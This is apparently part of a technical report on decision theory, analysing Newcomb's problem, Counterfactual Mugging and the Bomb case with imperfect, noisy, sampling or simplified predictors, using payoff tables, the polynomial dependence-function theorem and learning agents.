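With an exact call, an agent that one-boxes on "full" never sees an empty box. Its answer to "empty" therefore doesn't affect its return, and the top two policies tie. With flips, the same agent sees an empty box one time in ten, and taking the 1,000 dollars then adds 100 dollars to its average. Any error rate e above zero breaks the tie by 1,000e dollars.

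The last column shows why the phrase "90 percent accurate" can mislead. This predictor misjudges S("full") one time in ten for every policy. But an agent that one-boxes on "full" and two-boxes on "empty" always does what she predicted, because when she wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent sees this and takes both boxes. If we measured her accuracy by comparing her predictions with the agent's choices, it would be 100 percent for this agent and zero for one with the reverse policy.

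An agent that updates on what it sees takes both boxes either way. On seeing the million it compares 1,001,000 with 1,000,000, and on seeing an empty box it compares 1,000 with 0. It averages 101,000, while the updateless agent averages 900,100. When S saw only an error bit, updating cost nothing, but here S's answer to "full" also determines how often the box is full. One-boxing on "full" is better as long as the predictor's accuracy r satisfies

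r > M/(2M − K) = 0.50025.

The threshold for an opaque box is slightly higher, at 0.5005, because an agent that one-boxes there never gets the 1,000 dollars. With transparent boxes, the agent can still take the 1,000 dollars when it sees that the large box is empty.

Noise also allows evidential decision theory to evaluate two-boxing when the agent sees a full box. If the call is exact, two-boxing has probability zero in this case, and the theory cannot assign it an expected value. With a small error rate, the theory can assign one, and it recommends taking both boxes because the agent already sees the million and its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there.

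Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving a visible $1,000 behind may look strange, but they argue that it works because followers of functional decision theory will almost always see a full box, while followers of causal and evidential decision theory will almost always see an empty one. In a review of their theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this argument assumes the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good the pattern is for the agent. Someone who thinks that rationality applies to single acts can accept every number in the table and still take both boxes.

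### A predictor who asks about an empty box

When the prediction line calls S("empty") instead, the predictor fills the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box even after seeing that it is empty.

| On "full" | On "empty" | Exact call | With flips | Prediction matches choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |
| one box | two boxes | 1,000 | 100,900 | 100% |
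| two boxes | two boxes | 1,000 | 101,000 | 90% |
| two boxes | one box | 1,001,000 | 900,900 | 0% |

With or without noise, the best policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. The two policies that two-box on "empty" tie in the exact column. Flips break the tie, but both policies score far below the best one.

With noise, the best policy sometimes leaves the agent with nothing. When the call is exact, an agent that is willing to leave with only an empty box never sees one. With flips, it sees an empty box one time in ten and leaves with nothing, although it can see 1,000 dollars in the other box. It can work out that the predictor has made an error, since nothing else could have put an empty box in front of an agent like itself, but it must still take only the empty box. If S took both boxes on seeing an empty box, it would face one nine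 times in ten, and its average would be 101,000 dollars instead of 900,900.

### Counterfactual mugging with an unreliable Omega

In Counterfactual Mugging, S sees a coin and not a box. Let p be the chance that Omega correctly predicts whether S would hand over the 100 dollars on heads, whichever output S gives. With the prize of 10,000 on tails, the average gains are then:

- **Give:** ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000p = 5,000p − 50.
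- **Refuse:** ½ × 10,000(1 − p) = 5,000 − 5,000p.

Giving is better when p exceeds 0.505. This threshold is the same as the one for opaque boxes, with the stake in place of K and the prize in place of M. At p = 0.9, an agent that gives averages 4,450 dollars, while one that refuses averages 500, all of it from Omega's mistakes. If errors are not symmetric, giving is better when the chance of a prize on tails is more than one percentage point (100/10,000) higher for an agent that gives than for one that refuses.

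The coin matters too. If heads comes up with chance h, giving is better when

(1 − h)(2p − 1) × 10,000 > 100h.

With a 90 percent accurate Omega, this holds for any h below about 0.988, so an updateless agent would pay even if it had thought beforehand that heads was 98 percent likely.

When Omega predicts exactly, there is no tie for noise to break. The coin lands heads half the time regardless of S, so every agent reaches the branch in which its answer counts. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, however, S's policy determines which branches it reaches, and this matters for an agent that has to learn from repeated play.

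### A prediction stored in the state

Aryal and colleagues think that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. They passed the agent's policy directly to the environment. A more general, "fuzzy" form of infra-Bayesianism obtains an accurate predictor in another way. Its hypotheses may include distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction.

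In a fuzzy model of a Newcomb-like problem, the state contains a policy, which serves as the prediction, and a record of what the agent has seen. The agent starts each round with no information about which policy the state contains, and it judges each of its own policies by the worst case. If it does something the stored policy would not do on the same observation, the run ends in a contradiction and its probability disappears. The theory measures results as losses, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best possible outcome, which here is $1,001,000.

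This gives the right answer for the plain Newcomb problem. Suppose the agent two-boxes. If the stored policy is "one box", there is a contradiction, which counts as 1,001,000. If it is "two boxes", the agent gets 1,000, which is the worst case. If the agent one-boxes, the worst case is a stored "one box", worth 1,000,000. The prediction is correct in both worst cases, so the model doesn't need a separate assumption that the predictor is reliable.

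The method fails for transparent boxes with an exact call to S("full"). If an agent one-boxes on "full" and two-boxes on "empty", but the stored policy two-boxes on both, the large box is empty. The agent takes both boxes, as the stored policy would, and gets 1,000 dollars. The stored policy is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but no full box appears, so there is no contradiction. The agent's true return is 1,000,000 dollars, but its worst case in the model is 1,000, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes. An agent that relies on the model therefore has no reason to prefer one policy to the other, and will expect the large box to be empty whichever it follows.

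### Why learning needs the predictor's mistakes

In the noisy version of this model, the predictor still always fills the box for an agent that would one-box on "full", but she now also fills it with chance ε for an agent that would two-box. She therefore makes errors only about two-boxers, unlike in the symmetric flip. If the stored policy wrongly has the agent two-boxing on "full", the agent will now sometimes see a full box and take only that box, which contradicts the stored policy.

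With only one round, noise does not help. If ε = 0.1, an agent that always two-boxes gets $1,001,000 one time in ten and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $101,000. For an agent that one-boxes on "full" and two-boxes on "empty", the worst case is the false prediction, which leads to a contradiction one time in ten and to $1,000 otherwise. The contradiction also counts as $1,001,000, so this agent's worst-case average is the same $101,000.

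More rounds break the tie, because a contradiction in any round removes the whole run. If the prediction is false in every round, the run has a 0.81 chance of remaining after two rounds and a 0.35 chance after ten. The worst-case averages per round are:

| Rounds | Always two-box | One-box on "full", two-box on "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| 2 | 101,000 | 191,000 |
| 10 | 101,000 | about 652,000 |
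| 100 | 101,000 | about 966,000 |

The right-hand column approaches 1,000,000, which is what the policy actually earns. Any ε between 0 and 0.999 eventually has this effect, but a small ε takes a long time. At one error in a million, a false prediction has a 0.999 chance of lasting a thousand rounds, and the model is hardly better than one with an exact call.

Noise restores a condition called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if, for some best policy, every agent with a worse policy has some chance of reaching a situation where it acts differently from that best policy. In pseudocausal problems, the best result in the fuzzy model approaches the best result in the actual problem as the agent gives more weight to the long run.

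An exact call to S("full") violates the condition, because an agent that always two-boxes never sees the full box, where the best policy would have acted differently. An exact call to S("empty") satisfies it, because the agents that go wrong on "empty" see empty boxes all the time. Counterfactual Mugging satisfies it too, since an agent that refuses to pay still sees heads half the time. So perfect prediction causes trouble for this kind of learner when the learner must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when it must make a bad situation worse to prevent it.

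### Bomb

When the predictor can err, the bad situation sometimes arises, and the agent then bears the loss. The philosopher William MacAskill bases an objection to functional decision theory on such a case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The agent is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars. Left is free but contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she put nothing there. Her prediction is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb.

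According to MacAskill, an agent that follows functional decision theory takes Left. If its algorithm returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save 100 dollars. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory takes Right.

In a comment under MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai pointed out that the description does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction line is a call to S("no bomb") with a tiny chance of error, like the call to S("full") in the transparent Newcomb's problem. The best policy is then to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. An agent with this policy pays 100 dollars once in a trillion trillion cases, and updateless reasoning gives the same answer as common sense.

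The conflict appears only if the simulation saw a bomb, as in the version with S("empty"). Let e be the failure rate, and let D be the loss in dollars that the agent would count as equal to burning to death. If there is no bomb the agent takes Left, since it is free. What matters is the output on "bomb":

- **Left:** the box is safe with chance 1 − e, and with chance e the agent burns. The average loss is eD.
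- **Right:** the bomb is there with chance 1 − e, and the agent pays 100 to avoid it. The average loss is 100(1 − e).

An updateless agent takes Left, bomb and all, when D < 100(1 − e)/e.

| Failure rate | Largest D at which Left is better |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 |
| 1 in a million | 99,999,900 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about 10²⁶ |

No sane agent would take Left if the predictor were right 90 percent of the time. But with MacAskill's predictor, an agent would take Right only if it valued avoiding this death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Anyone willing to run a one-in-a-million risk of this death for 100 dollars values avoiding it at 100 million dollars at most, far below that threshold.

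The result depends on the agent fully believing the stated failure rate. Suppose the agent also gives a weight of one in a million to a world program in which the predictor is a fraud who places the bomb by tossing a coin. An agent that takes Left on seeing a bomb burns in half of those cases, so Left is better only if D is below about 200 million. At a weight of one in a thousand, the limit falls to about 200,000, and almost everyone should take Right. This doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, because he can stipulate the failure rate. But nobody has ever had grounds for that much confidence in a predictor, and taking Left may horrify people partly because they sensibly doubt that she is so reliable.

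### The agent already knows where it is

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he proposes, called Guaranteed Payoffs, and not on the averages. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring should choose the action with the highest utility. The agent sees the bomb, so it knows that Left means death and Right means losing 100 dollars. It is not in one of the cases where Left would have been safe. One reply is that a good Bayesian is never fully certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that people can be certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

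*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* responds that out of a trillion trillion agents that would take Left, all but one find no bomb and keep their 100 dollars, so an agent with this disposition virtually never ends up in the situation MacAskill describes. The count is correct, but MacAskill can accept it. He thinks we can assess dispositions as well as acts, and that the best disposition to have can lead to a wrong act. On this view, being the kind of agent that takes Left may be good, but taking Left on seeing the bomb is still a mistake.

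Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, rejects this way of posing the problem. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, and that the right test is how agents fare under that procedure. In Bomb, the procedure includes the predictor and her failure rate. Left is the best output according to the probabilities that define the case. MacAskill describes the case only from the point of view of someone for whom the rare failure has already happened.

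MacAskill objects that judging choices by the prior would mean ignoring evidence. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both, likes hummus better. The prior favours avocado, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the prior is used to judge whole policies, and the best policy by that standard is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich case, where nothing else depends on what the person would do after tasting. In Bomb, what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one, so the best policy requires a different act from the one that is best after updating.

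Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out choices much milder than the one in Bomb. An agent that sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb's problem knows what each action will bring, so the principle requires it to take both boxes. If the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and errs one time in ten, following the principle lowers the average payoff from 900,100 to 101,000. The principle also rules out paying Omega after heads. Bomb therefore raises the same disagreement between MacAskill and his opponents, but with a terrible loss on a branch so improbable that it barely affects the average.

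### Caring only about oneself

Dai thought one version of MacAskill's argument succeeds, at least for human beings. If the simulation saw exactly what the agent sees, an agent looking at a bomb cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Suppose it cares only about itself, whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference to it, because the simulation ends as soon as it chooses. If it is the real person, taking Left means burning. So it should take Right, however unlikely it is to be real.

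According to Dai, updateless decision theory cannot give this answer because its utility function ranges over histories of the world, which do not mark which person is "me". An agent that uses the theory cares about its copies as it does about itself. If it might be the simulation, it counts the 100 dollars that its answer would save the real person, and so chooses Left. Dai thinks humans plausibly do have the self-regarding values that the theory leaves out, which would be a problem for a decision theory meant for them. He sees no point in giving such values to an AI.

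Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but said that someone who hadn't done so could still rationally take Right. The commenter accepted this, then suggested that this person could adopt updateless reasoning from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only the copies that saw the bomb without having committed. Dai replied that the person would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for much longer before changing.

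Dai's argument works only if the predictor runs a simulation that the agent could mistake itself for. A predictor might be just as accurate using a method that involves no experience of seeing a bomb, such as a proof about the agent's code. The agent would then know that it was the real person, and a selfish agent would take Right. The updateless calculation would not change, because it uses only the output of S on "bomb" and the chance that the prediction differs from that output.

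## Which imperfect predictors amount to exact calls plus chance?

For a deterministic S, one exact call with a separate error rate for each output can reproduce any pair of values for a and b. But a and b cover only agents that always do the same thing. They don't determine how the predictor treats an agent that one-boxes seven times in ten, and some ways of treating that agent cannot be reproduced by any number of exact calls.

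### The dependence function

Let p be the chance that S one-boxes, and let F(p) be the chance that the predictor then predicts "one box". F is the dependence function. The numbers a and b are its two end points, F(1) and F(0), and the dependence gap is F(1) − F(0). If S draws fresh random bits at every call, the prediction and the choice are independent for any given p. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's average return is then

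M · F(p) + K(1 − p),

and an updateless agent picks the p that makes this largest.

For an exact call, F(p) = p. For the coin mixture with 90 percent accuracy, F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and for the predictor that always outputs "one box", F(p) = 1. All three are straight lines, so the agent never does better by mixing than by committing to one action, but a curved F can make mixing worthwhile.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) which dependence functions can come from running the agent and looking at what it does. They allow any finite number of actions and any number of "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. The mathematics for one predictor and two actions is short enough to give in full.

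### The polynomial theorem

Suppose the predictor runs S N times, sees the N resulting actions, and predicts by a fixed rule that may include coin tosses. She can produce F exactly when both F and 1 − F, the chances of the two predictions, can be written as polynomials in p and q = 1 − p of degree at most N with non-negative coefficients.

One direction follows from listing the possible samples. A particular sequence with k one-boxing actions and N − k two-boxing actions has probability pᵏqᴺ⁻ᵏ. Given that sequence, the predictor predicts "one box" with some probability between 0 and 1. F(p) is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all sequences, so it is a polynomial in p and q of degree at most N with no negative coefficients.

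For the other direction, we construct the predictor's rule from such a polynomial. Since p + q = 1, we can multiply terms by p + q without changing their value, and we do this until every term of F and of 1 − F has degree N. The two polynomials then add up to (p + q)ᴺ, in which the coefficient of pᵏqᴺ⁻ᵏ is the number of sequences with k one-boxing actions. Dividing F's coefficient by that number therefore gives a value between 0 and 1, which the predictor uses as her chance of predicting "one box" when k of the N samples one-boxed.

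The coin mixture is 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.9p + 0.1q, so one sample is enough. One sample can produce only functions of the form ap + bq, so the dependence function is a straight line for every predictor that makes a single exact call to a randomising S and then adds noise.

Some simple curves are impossible, such as Cooper and colleagues' example F(p) = 4pq, which is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 1 for an agent that tosses a fair coin. To get F(0) = 0, the predictor must never predict "one box" after seeing N two-boxing actions in a row. But however large N is, the coin-tossing agent also produces such a run with chance 1/2ᴺ, and to get F(1/2) = 1 the predictor must then always predict "one box". With two actions, the general test is that a nonconstant polynomial F must stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

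Lowering the peak slightly removes the conflict, but the predictor may then need many samples. F(p) = 3.6pq peaks at 0.9 and passes the test, yet two samples are not enough to produce it, even though it has degree two. This is because 1 − F = p² − 1.6pq + q² has a negative coefficient. Multiplying by p + q seven times is enough to remove all negative coefficients, and fewer times is not, so the predictor needs nine samples. If k of the nine one-boxed, it predicts "one box" with probability k(9 − k)/20.

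### Twins who take a majority vote

The main example in the paper is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora faces the decision twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. She believes that if she cooperates with chance p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with chance

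F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The last coefficient is negative, but rewriting the function in p and q gives

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²q + (1/2)pq² + (1/6)q³.

One sequence has three cooperative samples, three have two, three have one and one has none, so the chance of cooperating is 5/6 after two or three cooperative samples and 1/6 after one or none. Dorothea can thus think of Theodora as running three simulations of her at each awakening, then doing what the majority did with chance 5/6 and the opposite with chance 1/6.

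Dorothea's average payoff is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), because she gets 3 when Theodora cooperates twice and 2 when Dorothea herself defects.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | F(p) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88. Always cooperating and always defecting are equally good, at 75/36. Mixing helps because one defection among three simulations doesn't change the majority. If Dorothea defects rarely, two simulations will almost never defect at the same awakening, so she gains from her own defections while losing little of Theodora's cooperation.

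In Newcomb's problem with the same predictor, an agent would gain about 12 cents on average by two-boxing about one time in 4,000. The curvature matters in principle, but its effect on the payoff is negligible.

### What continuity and differentiability add

In a second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with chance 0.2, so she actually cooperates with chance 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's two awakenings both result in cooperation with that same chance, which means that at each awakening she cooperates with chance

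F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

Dorothea's average payoff is now 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always cooperate. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations reproduces F exactly.

Sampling can still approximate F(p) as closely as one likes. Suppose Theodora runs N simulations and applies F to the share that cooperated. When p = 0.5, the true value is 0.707. One sample gives 0.632, four give 0.690, and a hundred give 0.7065. Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is continuous, the largest error over all p shrinks to zero as N grows. They also prove that the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original one. Someone who only wants to know what updateless reasoning recommends can therefore treat a continuous predictor as a large number of exact calls plus chance.

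Another kind of approximation matches the value and slope of F at a single policy. Cooper and colleagues show that such a local model exists at a policy if and only if F is differentiable there. For example, the square-root function has value 0.949 and slope 0.422 at p = 1. A Theodora who runs one simulation, then cooperates with probability 0.949 if it cooperated and 0.527 if it defected, matches both numbers. She is a poor model of the real Theodora at p = 0, but an accurate one for small departures from full cooperation. A local model is therefore of little use for comparing distant policies, but it is enough for causal decision theory, which only requires checking whether an agent that expects to follow a policy would gain by departing from it.

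### Sampling the agent or reading its probabilities

A predictor who has the agent's source code might not need samples. She could read the agent's chance p of one-boxing directly from the code and respond to it in any way she likes. Suppose she fills the opaque box if p is at least 0.9 and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent's best policy is then to one-box with chance exactly 0.9, for an average payoff of 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000,100. She always predicts that this agent will one-box, so she is right 90 percent of the time. Her errors come entirely from the agent deliberately exploiting her threshold, not from noise in her method.

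| How the predictor decides whether to fill the box | Return at p = 1 | Return at p = 0.9 | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample one-boxes | 1,000,000 | 900,100 | 1 |
| At least nine of ten samples one-box | 1,000,000 | 736,199 | about 0.99999 |
| She reads p and finds it at least 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 0.9 |
| She reads p and finds it equal to 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |

Taking more samples does not turn the second predictor into the third. Even with a thousand samples and a cut-off of 900, an agent with p = 0.9 finds an empty box nearly half the time, because its sampled share falls below the cut-off about as often as above it. The third predictor's F jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.9, so the second predictor's F, which is continuous for any number of samples, cannot converge to it uniformly.

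The last row is Nozick's rule. In 1969, he stipulated that if the predictor foresees that the agent will consciously randomise, by tossing a coin or by going by the colour of the next object it sees, she leaves the opaque box empty. This makes mixing pointless, as he presumably intended, and a perfect predictor's dependence function then jumps at p = 1. No finite sample is certain to distinguish an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.9999 from one that always does, so an exact version of Nozick's predictor has to read the policy. But a sampling predictor can also make p = 1 the best policy. She could, for example, run S a hundred times and fill the box only if every run one-boxes, which gives F(p) = p¹⁰⁰.

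A predictor may not be able to read p exactly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out that extracting exact action probabilities from source code may not be feasible, whereas estimating them by sampling always is. Partly for this reason, they expect many realistic environments to respond continuously to the agent's policy. This seems a sensible default, though a predictor could easily read p from code that contains an explicit line such as "one-box with chance 0.9".

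### How a causal decision theorist can take one box

If the predictor runs the agent, the agent may be unsure, when choosing, whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Its self-locating credences are the probabilities it assigns to being each. Under causal decision theory, this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to one-box that it would otherwise lack. Suppose an exact predictor simulates the agent once, and the agent might therefore assign each possibility a credence of one half. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

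To model a predictor with 75 percent accuracy, Cooper and colleagues use the coin mixture, in which the predictor simulates the agent only if a fair coin lands tails. The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. This gives the problem the structure of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier awakening. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be that the coin landed heads.

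- **Halfing:** the agent was going to face the choice whatever the coin did, so it learns nothing and keeps a credence of 1/2 in each side. It splits the tails half equally between its two possible positions, and so has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation.
- **Thirding:** the agent weights each position by how many agents it expects to find there. The three positions get 1/3 each, including the simulation.

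If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, the simulation runs with probability 0.8, so there are 1.8 agents on average. Thirding then gives a credence of 0.8/1.8 = 4/9 to being the simulation, while halfing gives 0.4.

| Accuracy | Credence by halfing | One-boxing's margin | Credence by thirding | One-boxing's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/4 | 249,250 | 1/3 | 332,667 |
| 90% | 2/5 | 399,400 | 4/9 | 443,889 |
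| 100% | 1/2 | 499,500 | 1/2 | 499,500 |

Both methods favour one-boxing in all three rows, but only thirding always agrees with updateless reasoning. The thirding margin multiplied by the expected number of agents equals the updateless margin (443,889 × 1.8 ≈ 799,000), so the two margins always have the same sign. Halfing can give the wrong answer close to the break-even point. At 50.07 percent accuracy, a halfer facing the coin mixture has a credence of 0.0007 in being the simulation and takes both boxes, although one-boxing has the higher average return. If the predictor instead always simulates the agent and sometimes flips the result, the halfer's credence is 1/2 and it takes one box. The two predictors have the same dependence function, so the halfer's choice depends on a detail that doesn't affect its average return.

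Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies, causal decision theory with thirding always permits the best policy. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to every predictor that samples can reproduce and, using the local models, to every predictor with a differentiable F. They also give a version without simulations, in which the agent's credence in being the predictor depends on how fast the predictor's chances change with the agent's policy.

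Causal decision theory permits a policy if an agent that expects to follow it would not gain, by its own causal reasoning, from acting otherwise. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In the first twin example, Dorothea gives a credence of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of Theodora's six simulations. Three policies are then ratifiable: cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy available to her; always defecting; and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst. An updateless reasoner compares these policies directly and picks the first, while a causal decision theorist needs a further reason to prefer it.

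This approach also assumes that the simulated agent cares about the money the real agent will receive, but the purely selfish agent in Dai's discussion of Bomb does not. If the predictor uses no simulation, the agent must still be willing to think that it might itself be the predictor's prediction. To justify this, Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. A causal decision theorist could reasonably find this harder to accept than one-boxing.

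### Where no self-locating belief helps

A jump in the dependence function can make this strategy fail completely. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent receives a bottle of wine that a predictor has poisoned if she foresaw any positive chance of the agent drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. The case is easy to solve with updateless reasoning. Drinking with any probability p above zero has an expected value of −100p, so the agent should never drink.

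A causal decision theorist that expects to abstain believes that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is the predictor's model, its answer makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. So it drinks, and abstaining is not ratifiable. The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. The theory must give some credence to being an exact copy that exists, and treat the agent's choice in that case as determining what the copy does. It must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

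The results also require separate calls to randomise independently. Suppose an agent may buy one of two boxes for 1 dollar. A predictor simulates the agent and puts 3 dollars in the box the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation buys neither. With independent random bits, the agent should choose a box by flipping a fair coin and buy it, for an average gain of 50 cents. If both calls use the same random bits, any box the real agent buys is the one its simulation bought, which is empty, so the agent should buy nothing. This best policy is again not ratifiable, because an agent that expects to buy nothing thinks each box has a one-half chance of holding 3 dollars and would rather buy one.

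### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error in such environments. The agents keep an estimate of how much each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, the agent's current probability of one-boxing, so the predictor is the one-sample predictor, F(p) = p.

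They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. Here the learner gets rewards only as the real agent, not as the simulation. For any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box. A learner that settles on a policy with accurate estimates therefore earns 5 a round, whereas always one-boxing would earn 10.

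Every environment that depends continuously on the policy has a ratifiable policy, but the learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate never does this, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a broad class of learners, including a common type whose action probabilities vary smoothly, almost surely fails to converge.

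The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor forecasting the policy and not the action. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary model, in which rewards depend only on the action, is then enough. The flip program is such a version if its prediction line calls S with the same random bits that S will use for its choice. One-boxing then earns more on average, and the learner learns to take one box. If the prediction line uses fresh random bits, two-boxing always looks 1,000 better, and the learner learns to take both. The updateless calculation is the same in both cases, because at 90 percent accuracy a policy that one-boxes with probability p returns 101,000 + 799,000p on average.

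## What if the predictor runs a simplified version of the agent?

A predictor who has the agent's code may still be unable to run it exactly as the agent will. She may not know every detail the agent will see, or she may have less computing time. She can instead run S', a simplified version of the agent S. If S' agrees with S in nine cases out of ten, she predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, although nothing in her method is random.

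Dai mentions simplified versions of the agent's program, S, in one sentence of *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His examples are a subroutine S' that always returns the first bit of S's output and one that matches S on only some inputs. Soares and Fallenstein model an opponent who copies the agent 80 percent of the time by adding a source of randomness to their graph of the problem. They leave open how to treat opponents who rely on an imperfect model of the agent, because a general answer seems difficult.

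The question is easier when the code of S' is known. The programs in this section and the figures computed from them were derived for this report from Dai's remark and are not results from the literature.

```
def world(x):
    prediction = simplified(x)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = S(x)
    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000

def coarse_output(x):
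    return category(S(x))

def short_input(x):
    return S(summary(x))

def step_limit(x):
    result = run(S, x, T)
    return "two boxes" if result is None else result
```

Any of the last three functions can replace simplified(). run(S, x, T) runs S on x for at most T steps and returns None if S has not finished by then. In each case, the agent needs to know what outputting "one box" on x implies about the prediction.

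### Keeping only part of the output

Suppose S returns a page of reasoning followed by its choice, and category() keeps only the choice. The discarded reasoning doesn't affect the boxes. If S chooses "one box" on x, the prediction is certain to be "one box", so this is an exact call.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives a similar account of the perfect predictor. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan (2021) asked him what information a prediction loses if it always matches the choice. Garrabrant answered that he would then posit only one thing, what the agent does, which goes into both how the boxes are filled and what the agent chooses. His essay *Saving Time* places an abstract model of the action causally before the filling of the boxes. If that model includes which boxes the agent takes, it can leave out everything else.

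A predictor can also keep the wrong part of the agent's program. Suppose S returns two bits. The first encodes whether the agent reaches for the opaque box first, and the second encodes whether it then takes the other box too. The predictor reads only the first bit, and predicts "one box" if the agent reaches for the opaque box first. If nine in ten past agents took only the opaque box and the tenth then took the clear one too, she was right 90 percent of the time. But S can output "opaque box first, then the clear one" and collect 1,001,000 dollars every time. She would also predict "one box" if the agent took only the opaque box, so one-boxing gives up 1,000 dollars for nothing.

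### Ten situations, one of them simulated

Garrabrant describes a coarse copy as a deterministic function of the detailed original. This is true of category(S(x)), which anyone who knows S(x) can compute, but not of S(summary(x)), because S may return different outputs for x and summary(x). If the two inputs differ, we can't infer anything about the prediction from S outputting "one box" on x.

Suppose the agent meets Newcomb's problem in one of ten equally likely situations. One is "typical", a plain room with two boxes. The other nine each add a detail, such as a cold room or a scratched box. The predictor ignores these details and always calls S("typical").

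Consider an agent that one-boxes in "typical" and eight other situations but two-boxes when the room is cold. The predictor always expects it to one-box, so she is right 90 percent of the time. Her accuracy alone doesn't distinguish her from a predictor who calls S on the real situation and flips the result one time in ten. The table compares the two predictors.

| Policy | Return if she calls S("typical") | Hit rate | Return if she flips S(x) | Hit rate |
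|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box in all ten | 1,000,000 | 100% | 900,000 | 90% |
| Two-box only in the cold room | 1,000,100 | 90% | 820,100 | 90% |
| One-box only in "typical" | 1,000,900 | 10% | 180,900 | 90% |
| Two-box in all ten | 1,000 | 100% | 101,000 | 90% |
| Two-box only in "typical" | 100 | 10% | 820,100 | 90% |

If the predictor calls S("typical"), the agent's best policy is to one-box in the typical situation and two-box in the other nine. The opaque box then contains the million in all ten situations, and the agent gets the extra 1,000 dollars in nine, for an average of 1,000,900 dollars. This policy lowers the predictor's accuracy from 90 percent to 10 percent, even though her method hasn't changed and she still predicts perfectly what S does in the situation she simulates.

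When the predictor's errors come from random flips, her hit rate stays at 90 percent for every deterministic policy, provided the agent doesn't see the boxes' contents, so the rate depends only on her method. When the errors come from a shortened input, the hit rate also depends on the agent, and a rate measured on past agents may not hold for one that optimises against her.

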